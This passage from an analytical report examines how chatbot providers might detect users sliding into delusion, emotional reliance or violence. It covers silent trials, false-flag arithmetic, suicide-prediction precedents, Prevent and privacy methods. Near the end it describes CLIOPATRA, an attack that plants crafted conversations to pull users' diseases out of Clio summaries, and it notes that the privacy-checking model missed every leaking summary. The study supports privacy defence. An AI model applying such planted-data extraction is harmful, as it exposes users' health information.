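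For a chatbot, the provider would freeze the detector and its threshold, record the flags, and follow both flagged and unflagged users. A purely random sample of 10,000 unflagged users might include only a handful with signs of psychosis, so the provider should follow more of the users just below the threshold and weight the results to correct for oversampling them.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, so the trial should probably last several months. It also needs outcomes from outside the chat:

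- For reliance, users can answer repeated questions about sleep, work and friends.
- For delusion, a clinician should interview them.
- For violence, there would probably be too few attacks to count, even in a trial that covered every ChatGPT user for a year.

The violence detector would therefore need a substitute outcome, such as a threat assessor's judgment of the whole case. *AI as an intervention* recommends a similar approach in medicine, where a silent trial can measure an earlier outcome related to the one that matters. But using the assessor's judgment would test whether the detector agrees with the assessor, and nobody knows how often the assessor is right.

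*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials, even in healthcare. A provider should therefore publish its plan before the trial starts, including what will count as a case, so that it cannot later choose a definition that makes the scores look more accurate.

### When someone in the trial is in danger

A silent trial is easier to defend in a hospital than on a chatbot service. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output, but they still read the X-rays and treated patients as usual. A chatbot user may have no one else who would notice he is in danger. If the detector flagged someone who had described a plan to kill himself, the provider would record the danger without doing anything to help him.

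The provider can avoid the worst of this by running only the new score silently and keeping existing safeguards, such as crisis messages and human review of threats. A reviewer would see any explicit plan for suicide or violence, whatever the score. This loses some information, because help may change what happens to the users at most serious risk. The provider should report those users separately and not count them as false alarms if they recover.

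A chatbot company can also run the detector on old logs, using only the data available up to each day, and then ask users what happened next. Because the events are already over, the company doesn't have to ignore warnings it could have acted on. But people who died, fell seriously ill or left the service are the least likely to reply, so this method cannot fully replace a live trial.

How long a trial can acceptably withhold warnings depends on the harm and on what the provider could do about it. For emotional reliance, a few months seems defensible, because the harm usually builds slowly and a mistaken warning could spoil a relationship that helps someone. A trial that covers delusion needs clinicians who can review the worst cases every few days and have the authority to intervene. An outside ethics board should set these rules before the trial begins, because the provider has an interest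 in both good results and low costs.

### What the score adds to a simple rule

Instead of using statistics, a provider could flag anyone who explicitly states an intention to kill themselves or someone else. That rule would have caught Chail's message about assassinating the Queen. A more complex score is only worth using if it finds people the rule misses, or finds the same people earlier.

To compare the rule and the score fairly, testers should have both flag the same number of people. Suppose a test includes 100 users who later came to harm, and each method flags 1,000 people. The rule finds 50 of the 100, and the score finds 60, including 45 that the rule also found. The score therefore adds 15 people but misses 5 that the rule caught, so using both might be best if reviewers can handle the extra flags. Testers should also record how many days of warning each method gives.

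The simple rule needs testing too. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran a word list and a moderation model over 1.5 million user messages to find abuse aimed at chatbots. The two flagged largely different messages (kappa = 0.12). Of the word list's hate flags that people checked, only 1.3% were correct.

The statistics can add the most for delusion and reliance, which a rule that flags explicit threats would usually miss. For reliance, the statistics must also outperform another simple method, asking users a few questions about how they are doing. For violence, a provider has little reason to prefer a complicated score until it can show that the score works better than flagging explicit threats.

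### The gambling precedent

Online gambling companies already compare customers' behavior to find people at risk. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, requires operators to monitor customers for signs of harm, act on them and evaluate the results. These duties became stricter in October 2019, according to GREO, a gambling research organization. The Commission's *Remote customer interaction* later set a minimum list of indicators: spending, patterns of spending, time, gambling behavior, contact from the customer, use of gambling management tools, and account details. The Commission also proposed that operators respond automatically to strong signs of harm and measure the effect on each customer as well as overall.

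Researchers often check their models against self-exclusion, in which customers ask an operator to bar them from gambling. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* found that models worked reasonably well across countries and operators. Warning signs included making frequent deposits within a session and using several payment methods.

Other studies use questionnaires to identify problem gamblers. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* reports high accuracy from data on customers' play. It also supports earlier evidence that some problem gamblers never exclude themselves from gambling, and that some people who do are not problem gamblers. A model trained on self-exclusion therefore partly predicts who will ask for help rather than who has a gambling problem.

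*Online Problem Gambling* summarizes a study in which Braverman and Shaffer grouped 530 sports bettors by their first month of play. In the high-risk group, 70% later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. That is a strong result from one month's data if few of the other bettors did the same. But people also close betting accounts because they are bored, so 70% is not the share of the group who had a gambling problem. Many of the studies listed in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* also used data from a single operator, which doesn't include what customers lose elsewhere.

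Accurate prediction does not show that contacting flagged customers helps them. An operator could test this by contacting a randomly chosen half of them and comparing later losses and well-being in the two halves. Even self-exclusion, a much stronger step than a message, may not have a lasting effect. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* describes a study in which people who came back after excluding themselves spent as much as before.

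Chatbot use is most comparable to gambling in cases of emotional reliance, where time spent and late-night use resemble the signs that gambling operators use. A chatbot provider could create something like self-exclusion by letting users set limits or lock themselves out, and then study who does so.

The comparison with gambling works poorly for delusion. A gambling company records every stake and loss in money, and losing money is part of the harm, whereas a chatbot company has to infer beliefs from ambiguous text. Gamblers who exclude themselves also know that something is wrong, but a user in a delusional spiral often does not. The comparison fails almost completely for radicalization, because there is no common, dated event to check a model against.

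### What providers have published

No provider appears to have published results from any of the six tests for a detector that identifies individual users with delusions, emotional reliance or radicalization. The closest published results concern conversations or the chatbot's replies.

| Test | Closest published result from a provider |
|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | Anthropic: one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Microsoft: one person's labels on chatbot replies |
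| Difficult non-cases | Microsoft: precision on Replika replies, many with role play |
| Later data | None |
| Calibration | Microsoft: average error on replies to artificial prompts |
| Language, culture, age and diagnosis | None |
| Silent trial | None |

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. These scores don't measure how many users in danger Anthropic finds, though they are easy to mistake for detection rates.

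For delusion, there is some outside evidence about OpenAI's tools. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But Adler was studying a case he already knew about, and his result doesn't show how often the tools would wrongly flag ChatGPT's messages to a novelist.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes classifiers, blocklists and other tools that flag accounts for possible violence so that trained staff can review them. It acknowledges that people also discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, and that automated systems may miss a user's intent. OpenAI does not say how many of the flags its reviewers reject, although it could count them without a new study.

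## How rare harms lead to false flags

A detector can do well on all of these tests and still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the harm is rarer than its false flags. If 1 user in 1,000 is in trouble and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the others, it will produce about ten false flags for every real case, even if it catches everyone in trouble.

### Calculating precision

Precision is the share of flags that are real cases. Real cases that the detector flags make up a fraction of all users equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. False flags make up a fraction equal to the share of unaffected users times the detector's false positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. So:

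precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users and a base rate of 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These error rates, and those in later chatbot examples, are illustrations because providers have not published real ones.

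- 70,000 users are affected, and the detector flags 90% of them, or 63,000.
- 99,930,000 users are unaffected, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 999,300.
- Of the 1,062,300 flags, 63,000 are right, so the precision is 5.9%.

If the specificity is 99.9%, the false flags fall to 99,930 and precision rises to 38.7%. Most flags are still wrong, although the detector wrongly flags only one unaffected user in a thousand. Raising sensitivity to 100% at this specificity would increase precision only to 41.2%.

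The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and compares different harms. The rate for emotional attachment also comes from OpenAI. The rate for violence is an assumption, since nobody has counted how many users are moving towards violence.

| Harm and base rate | Precision at 99% specificity | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment, 0.15% | 11.9% | 57.5% | 93.1% |
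| Possible psychosis or mania, 0.07% | 5.9% | 38.7% | 86.3% |
| Movement towards violence, 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

For half the flags to be right, the detector can wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,600 unaffected users for psychosis, and about 1 in 111,000 for violence. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

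### Adding human review

A provider can have trained staff read each flagged case before anyone acts on it. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the real cases they see and correctly reject 95% of the false ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. With a classifier specificity of 99.9%, the numbers for psychosis or mania are:

| Stage | Real cases | Unaffected users | Precision |
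|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 70,000 | 99,930,000 | |
| Flagged by the classifier | 63,000 | 99,930 | 38.7% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 50,400 | about 5,000 | 91% |

Precision is much better, but the two stages together now find only 72% of the real cases, because reviewers reject some that the classifier had caught. At ten minutes each, reviewing 162,930 cases takes about 27,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for roughly 680 people. A service the size of ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, would need about 8,100 reviewers. Ten minutes is also very little time to read a long history. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours for Allan Brooks's conversation.

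Review helps less for violence. With the same error rates, reviewers would confirm 720 real cases and about 5,000 false ones, so only one confirmed case in eight would be real.

The assumption that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's is doubtful, because both read the same text. Many of the 99,930 false flags would come from novelists, role-players and members of small religious groups, whose conversations can mislead a person for the same reasons they misled the classifier. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 30% of false flags instead of 5%, precision after review would be 63%. Trained raters in the Stanford-led study agreed only moderately about which messages were delusional, so a 5% error rate on the hardest conversations seems optimistic.

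Shared mistakes can, however, raise sensitivity. If the classifier misses the subtle cases that a reviewer would also miss, the real cases that reach reviewers are the obvious ones, and reviewers will confirm more than 80% of them. The two stages together could then find up to 80% of real cases instead of 72%.

Reviewers add the most when they have information that the classifier lacked, such as the user's answers to a few direct questions. The provider should also mix some unflagged cases into the reviewers' queue without marking them. Otherwise reviewers will know that every case was flagged, which may influence their judgment, and the provider won't learn how often they would judge an ordinary user's relationship with the chatbot to be harmful.

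### Checking the same people every week

A specificity of 99.9% applies to one check. A provider that scores everyone weekly gives each unaffected user 52 chances a year to receive a false flag. If the weeks were independent, the share flagged at least once would be:

1 − 0.999^52 = 5.1%

Weekly checks with 99.9% specificity would flag about 5% of unaffected users within a year, or about 5 million people on a service with 100 million users. Daily checks at the same specificity would flag 31%, and weekly checks at 99% would flag 41%. To keep the yearly figure to 0.1%, the provider would need a weekly specificity of about 99.998%.

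In practice, false flags are correlated from week to week. If a novel about an assassin triggers the detector in March, its author will probably trigger it again in April. In the extreme case, the detector would flag only the same 0.1% of unaffected users every week. The share of unaffected users flagged at least once in a year therefore lies between 0.1% and 5.1%, and a provider can measure it by counting how many different people it flags.

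The total is about 5.2 million false flags a year, whether they fall repeatedly on the same people or are spread across different people. If they fall on the same people, a reviewer who clears someone can record that and save time later, but the record could also lead the provider to ignore the user if he later becomes ill. If they are spread out, each person suffers less but many more are affected.

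This also determines how much evidence a repeated flag provides. If false flags were independent from week to week, an unaffected user would have a one in a million chance of being flagged in both of two given weeks, so two flags in a row would be strong evidence of a real problem. But if the same novelists trigger the detector every week, the second flag adds almost no evidence.

### Correcting a measured rate

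False flags also distort estimates of how common a harm is. The correction that recovered 20 affected users from 65 flags in the group of 1,000 has this general form:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The result becomes very delicate when the harm is rare. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 0.07% of users:

| Specificity | Share of unaffected users wrongly flagged | True rate |
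|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.078% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.067% |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.022% |
| 99.93% | 0.07% | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.95%, the harm is less than a third as common as the observed rate suggests. At 99.93%, false positives alone would produce the observed rate, so every flag could be false. The detector may therefore have found a problem affecting one user in 4,500 or nothing at all, depending on a difference of 0.02 percentage points in specificity. Telling these two specificities apart would take roughly 50,000 users who the provider had confirmed by other means were unaffected.

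A cheaper option is for the provider to have clinicians assess a random sample of the flagged users, which measures precision directly. If 29% of the flags are correct, then about 0.02% of all users are real cases that the detector caught. Dividing that figure by the detector's sensitivity, which is still hard to measure, gives the share of all users who are real cases, including those it missed.

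OpenAI has not published the error rates behind its 0.07% figure, so the true rate could be higher or lower. A detector that raised no false flags but caught only 45% of cases would report a rate of 0.07% when the true rate was 0.16%. If the true rate is lower, the earlier precision figures are too high. With a base rate of 0.022%, the detector with 99.9% specificity would have a precision of 17% instead of 38.7%.

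### The record in suicide prediction

Hospitals and researchers have faced this problem for years when trying to predict suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most scored at least 0.80 on overall measures of accuracy. But for deaths by suicide, most models had a precision of 1% or less, meaning that at most 1 in 100 of the people they flagged died by suicide.

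Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that machine learning models were no better than older questionnaires, and too inaccurate either for screening or for choosing who should get intensive care. They combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the models identified only about 45% of the people who later harmed themselves or died, with a specificity of 93% to 95%. Precision was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm treated in hospital.

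Precision depended heavily on who was in the study. One model had a precision of 90% when tested on 600 children in emergency departments, but the researchers had chosen a sample in which nearly half the children had harmed themselves. At the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%. Testing a chatbot detector on equal numbers of deluded and healthy users will similarly overstate its precision in a population where delusions are rare.

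The review uses the positive likelihood ratio to estimate how the models would perform elsewhere. This ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more likely a model is to flag a real case than an unaffected person. The pooled ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. The table shows the precision of a model with a ratio of 10, slightly above the highest pooled value.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision |
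|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The chatbot examples above assumed ratios of 90 to 9,000. A detector with a ratio of 10 and a base rate of 0.07% would have a precision of only 0.7%.

Recent models of the kind that underlies chatbots have the same problem. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports on a model that flagged the 5% of US veterans at highest predicted risk after they left a psychiatric hospital. Over 180 days, the flagged group included 45% of those who died by suicide, but only 1.6% of the flags were right. Over 7 days, only 0.19% were right, because fewer people die in a week than in six months. Narrowing the window to better time an intervention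 therefore makes a larger share of the flags false. These results are probably not independent of the 2025 review, which lists a veterans' model with almost identical figures.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more favourable to such models. They found 167 models, identified five that performed well on outside data, and argue that doctors who have to ration care already judge risk, but less consistently than models do. However, researchers had tested only 14 of the models on outside data, and Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues judged every development study to be at high risk of bias.

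The two 2025 reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues mainly ask whether a model ranks patients correctly and gives accurate probabilities. Spittal and colleagues put more weight on whether the people a model flags go on to harm themselves. A model can do well by the first measure even if most of the people it flags do not harm themselves. For example, if it flags 1,000 patients, giving each a 1% risk of suicide, and 10 of them die by suicide, its probabilities are accurate but 990 of the flags are false.

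How much of this applies to chatbots depends on the harm. Suicide models forecast an event that may never happen, mostly from hospital records. A delusion detector uses the user's own words to identify something already present, so it could plausibly reach a much higher likelihood ratio. A detector of movement towards violence is closer to the suicide models, because it also has to forecast what someone will do. Its target also has a lower base rate, and there are hardly any past cases to train it on.

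### Referrals to Prevent

Britain's Prevent programme, which tries to find people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, reviews referrals in two stages. The referrals come from teachers, police officers, doctors, relatives and others who are worried about someone. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers first assess each referral. They can then pass it to a Channel panel, a local group that may include social workers and mental health staff. The panel decides whether to adopt the case and offer support such as mentoring.

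In the year to September 2025, Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals in England and Wales and panels adopted 1,810 of them, or 18%, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. The more detailed figures in the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) cover the year to March 2025:

| Outcome | Referrals | Share |
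|---|---|---|
| No further action | 2,636 | 30% |
| Directed to other services, such as schools or health care | 4,363 | 50% |
| Discussed by a panel but not adopted | 255 | 3% |
| Adopted | 1,472 | 17% |
| Still open | 52 | 1% |

Prevent's outcomes don't divide neatly into real cases and false alarms, so the 17% shouldn't be read as its precision. Half the referrals went to other services, so many of these people presumably needed help of some kind. The 2,636 referrals marked "no further action" are ambiguous too. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-terrorism* (2026), a minister said these people had been found not to be at risk of radicalization. But according to the Home Office statistics, the category also includes people who were already receiving support and people who were too dangerous for Prevent to manage.

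Adoption does not prove that a referral was right either. Panels adopt some cases only to assess them further. Nobody knows how many of the people they support would otherwise have turned to violence, which is partly why the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) calls it "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism, though the same report found evidence that the programme helps those who receive support.

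The adoption rate also depends on when officials count a case as adopted. From 2015/16 to 2023/24, when they counted it only once the person had consented to support, the rate averaged 9%. They now count it when the panel makes its decision. In the year to March 2025, 767 people consented, about 9% of referrals, so most of the apparent rise in that year comes from the new definition. A provider that reported how many flags its reviewers "confirmed" could change its results just as easily by redefining that word.

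Publicity also affects the number of referrals. They rose by 39% in the latest year, and Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reports that David Anderson, a former Independent Prevent Commissioner, suggested that attention to the Southport murders of July 2024 probably caused a surge in early 2025. The National Audit Office says panels now discuss more borderline cases, which raises the risk that different areas will decide similar cases differently. Chatbot reviewers could also face more borderline cases, with the same risk of inconsistent decisions, if a provider lowered its threshold after a widely reported attack.

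Prevent also misses people. Officials received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana before he murdered three girls in Southport, and closed his case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. A reviewer could similarly reject a classifier's correct flag because the case doesn't fit the written definition.

Prevent therefore can't provide an error rate for a chatbot detector, but it gives an idea of how much work reviewers can handle. About 200 referrals a week, many from people who know the person concerned, have strained the system. The violence detector in the example above, with 99.9% specificity, would produce about 100,900 flags a week.

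### When a weak flag is good enough

A flag with low precision can still be useful. A smoke alarm is worth having even if burnt toast usually sets it off, because checking the kitchen takes little effort and ignoring a fire could be disastrous. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* makes this argument against critics of suicide prediction. It proposes judging a model by its net benefit, which is the good done for real cases minus the harm done to people flagged by mistake.

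Some economic studies have worked out how precise a suicide model must be to justify the cost of acting on its flags. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites one for US primary care. The cheaper response was a plan for what the patient will do in a crisis, known as a safety plan, with follow-up phone calls. At a specificity of 95%, this was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the minimums were 1.7% and 0.2%. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* gives similar minimums of about 1% for safety plans with calls and 2% for intensive therapy.

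By that standard, several of the models that seem useless when judged on precision alone could justify a phone call. A chatbot provider can use the same reasoning, but it can't adopt the same minimums, because they depend on how well safety plans work and what American clinics pay for them.

Let p be the probability that a particular user is a real case. Let F be the cost of acting on a false flag, and M the cost of missing a real case, meaning the harm that the response would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The provider should act when doing nothing costs more, which happens when:

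p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of missing a real case, compared with acting on a false flag | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 999 times as high | 0.1% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One ninth as high | 90% |

The same set of flags can therefore be accurate enough for one response and far too inaccurate for another. The flags for psychosis or mania include 63,000 true ones and 99,930 false ones, and their net benefit can be measured in real cases helped. If a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a false flag, the false flags cancel out the benefit of about 1,000 true ones, leaving a net benefit of about 62,000. If the response harms healthy people so much that a false flag is as harmful as a missed case, the net benefit is about −37,000, and the provider would do better to ignore the flags.

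Missing a case of violence may lead to enormous harm, but M counts only the harm that the response would prevent. If an attack is a thousand times as bad as a false accusation, but the response stops only one attack in fifty, M is 20 times F and the minimum probability is about 5%. The illustrative detector's 0.9% is far too low to justify that response. A response that prevents no harm has an M of zero, so no probability is high enough to justify it, even if a false flag does little damage.

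The probability p must also be the individual user's, whereas precision is an average over everyone flagged. Suppose 500 flagged users each have a 76% chance of being real cases and another 500 each have a 2% chance. Precision is then 39%. If the response is justified only when p is at least 10%, the provider should act on the first 500 and not the others, even though precision is well above 10%.

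Staff time also limits the choice of threshold. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports that health systems choose their thresholds partly by how many patients they can help. A threshold that makes sense on cost alone may flag more cases than reviewers can read. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns that frequent false positives can cause "alarm fatigue", in which staff stop taking the alarms seriously.

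If a response is easy to provide and harmless enough, a provider may not need flags. In the example with 99.9% specificity, the detector misses 7,000 real cases, so an unflagged user has about a 0.007% chance of being a real case. If the minimum probability that justifies a response is lower than that, the provider should give the response to everyone. Similarly, for patients treated in hospital for self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing every patient's needs and offering all of them aftercare that trials have shown to work, instead of sorting them into high and low risk.

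## Protecting privacy while comparing users

A provider can offer everyone the same help without working out who is in trouble, but to respond to particular people it must compare users. This intrudes on their privacy in three ways: the provider analyses the conversations of millions of people, nearly all of them well, to establish what is normal; it infers something about one person's mental state; and it shows the result to somebody, such as a reviewer, a relative or the police. Each intrusion needs its own protection. For example, publishing only averages protects the millions whose conversations were analysed, but not a user who has been flagged to a reviewer.

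### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed, looking for words and phrases that suggested distress. When it found any, it emailed the subscriber links to the tweet and to advice on offering support. Nobody told the people who had written the tweets. A petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, claimed that the program was analysing more than 900,000 accounts by the day after its launch.

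According to Samaritans, critics objected that nobody had asked for consent, that people would censor their tweets and that bullies could use the alerts too. The charity suspended Radar after nine days, closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted its data.

Samaritans had argued that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter reprinted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). An email from a respected charity carries more weight than the original tweet, and few people would expect their words to trigger such an email. The regulator concluded that Radar had probably handled sensitive data about mental health, had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law.

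The regulator also treated false flags as a privacy problem. In its letter, it questioned whether the system could be fair to the people it flagged if, as media reports suggested, only 4% of its alerts were genuine. A chatbot provider could face the same question, since the illustrative psychosis detector with 99% specificity had a precision of only 5.9%.

Samaritans also argued, as a fallback, that the law allowed it to process data to protect someone's vital interests. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) points out that this exemption is for matters of life and death, such as giving a hospital the medical history of someone badly hurt in a road accident. A provider might rely on it for a user who has just described a suicide plan, but it would be a poor justification for scanning everyone else.

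### Consent and silence

Chatbot users, unlike Twitter users, know that a program reads what they write. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with insomnia wants it to use her words to answer her, and she could reasonably refuse to let the provider use them to diagnose her. If the provider concludes from them that she is becoming manic, it has created new information that she did not supply and may not know. The conclusion could be wrong, and it might stay on her account long after she has forgotten the conversation.

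She might also stop talking about her sleep. The evidence from Radar on this point is weak. Critics predicted that people would censor themselves, but nine days was too short to find out. The effect could be smaller on a chatbot, because no follower receives an alert, or larger, because some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

If users write less openly once they know they are monitored, the detector would also become less effective. Suppose it finds 90% of users who write about suicidal thoughts, and a fifth of these users stop writing about them after learning of the monitoring. The detector would then find only 72% of the original group, and those who stopped would lose any benefit they got from the chatbot's replies. The provider might also mistake the drop in suicidal messages for an improvement in users' wellbeing. It could check by announcing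 the monitoring in different regions at different times, and by surveying users anonymously to see whether their distress had fallen as much as their messages suggested.

### Differential privacy

The norm is the easiest part to protect. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in what one person contributed. A method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

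Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, what one person wrote can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result 2.7 times as likely. An ε of 5 gives weak protection, since it allows a result to become 148 times as likely.

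Providers can meet the definition by adding random noise. Suppose a provider wants to publish the average weekly hours of use in a group. One person can change the group's total by at most 168 hours, the length of a week. For an ε of 0.1, the provider adds or subtracts a random amount from the total, averaging 1,680 hours. In a group of a million users, this changes the average by about six seconds. In a group of 1,000, it changes the average by about 1.7 hours, enough to make the norm unreliable. The noise therefore distorts averages more for narrow groups, such as teenagers who use a companion app in Hindi, than for broad ones.

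Each publication also weakens privacy, because the values of ε add up. Publishing norms weekly with an ε of 0.1 each time gives a total of 5.2 over a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the provider would need about five times as much noise, which is still only about half a minute for a million users.

Differential privacy does not stop people from applying a pattern found across users to someone they know. If the statistics show that people who chat all night tend to be lonely, a flatmate who hears typing at 4 a.m. can conclude that the typist is lonely, even if the typist's chats were never in the data.

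### Why an individual flag cannot be differentially private

Now suppose the result is a flag that the provider sees on a named person's account. In D, this person is in a delusional spiral. In D′, the same person's conversations are healthy and everyone else's are unchanged. Applied to the result "flagged", the definition becomes:

sensitivity ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

A useful detector must flag people in trouble far more often than healthy people, which this limit prevents unless ε is large. At an ε of 1, a detector could flag 73% of real cases only if it also flagged 27% of unaffected users. On a service with 100 million users and a base rate of 0.07%, that would produce about 27 million false flags a week, and only about 0.2% of all flags would be correct. The detector in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, requires an ε of at least 6.8, which allows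 one person's data to make a flag 900 times as likely.

Any flag that depends on a user's conversations reveals something about those conversations to whoever sees it, and a better algorithm can't change that. A flag can reveal very little only if it hardly depends on the conversations.

### Scoring on the user's own device

Hsu and colleagues faced the same obstacle in a different problem, giving people goods that they want without revealing what they want. Anyone who sees what a person received can guess their preference. Their solution was to relax the definition so that each person's own result may depend on their data as much as necessary, while the results that everyone else receives may hardly depend on it at all. This is called joint differential privacy. If M(D)₋ᵢ stands for the results of everyone except person i, and D and D′ differ only in that person's data, the condition is:

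Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ

The billboard lemma gives a simple way to achieve it. The provider publishes a differentially private result for everyone to see, as if on a billboard, and each person combines it with their own data. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) uses the lemma to calculate payments, but it would work for chatbot users too:

1. The provider publishes a norm with noise added, such as the average of 5 hours a week and standard deviation of 4 from the earlier example.
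2. A user's phone finds 17 hours in its own records for the week.
3. The phone works out her z, here 3, and shows it only to her.

This protects the user even if all the other users compare their results. If her hours had been different, the records on their phones would be the same, so their results could change only through the published norm. Because that norm is differentially private, they could learn very little about her.

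Because only the user sees the score, a false alarm also does her less harm than having a reviewer look at her account would. Showing her the score is therefore justified at a lower probability that the relationship is harmful, under the rule for acting on a flag.

However, the lemma protects users from one another and assumes they can trust whoever calculates the norm. The provider still holds the conversations and could calculate the same score on its own servers. To prevent this, the provider would have to store the conversations only on users' devices or encrypt them so that it could not read them, and then find another way to collect the data for the norm.

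The bigger loss is outside help, since nobody else will know about a result that the user ignores. On-device scoring therefore suits emotional reliance best, because someone who is uneasy about their chatbot use may welcome a comparison and can act on it. A person in a delusional spiral may dismiss the comparison or take it as proof of being special. On-device scoring is nearly useless against violence. Jaswant Singh Chail already knew what he was planning, and the scoring would not have warned the people who needed to know. A user could agree in advance to let the device alert a friend, but differential privacy cannot protect the result that the friend would see.

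The provider would also have trouble checking whether the scores were right. It would need volunteers to share their scores and speak to a clinician, and people in the middle of a delusion are probably among the least likely to volunteer.

### Can summaries leak?

Averages do not show what worrying conversations are about, so providers use model-written summaries such as Clio's, which have safeguards but no formal privacy guarantee. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example of information that can get past safeguards. If a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" and 29% "medium" in frustration, the remaining one must be "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

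*CLIOPATRA* tested a more deliberate attack, in which an outsider adds specially written conversations to the data and then reads the published summaries. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to infer the disease. With Claude models running the system, the attack succeeded for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for an educated guess without the summaries. Some other models leaked much more.

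A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when a summary seemed to contain the answer. With Claude models, its guesses were always right. But as the number of chats grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of targets it exposed fell from 26% to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. In this test, Clio's last safeguard, a model that checks summaries for private information, caught none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating.

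Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker would not know when a study was collecting data or what the researchers were asking, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published summaries. The team could not identify any users, but it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

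This is more reassuring about strangers than about people involved in a study, who might know both its question and its dates. *CLIOPATRA* raises the possibility of a researcher who designs a malicious study and also plants conversations. Anthropic discusses researchers who do the first and outsiders who do the second, but not one person who does both. Its case also assumes that each study draws a new random sample. The company says it would reconsider the risks if it supported research that follows people over time, as a study of trajectories would.

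Google researchers built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it estimates the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, so it cannot repeat a detail from someone's chat.

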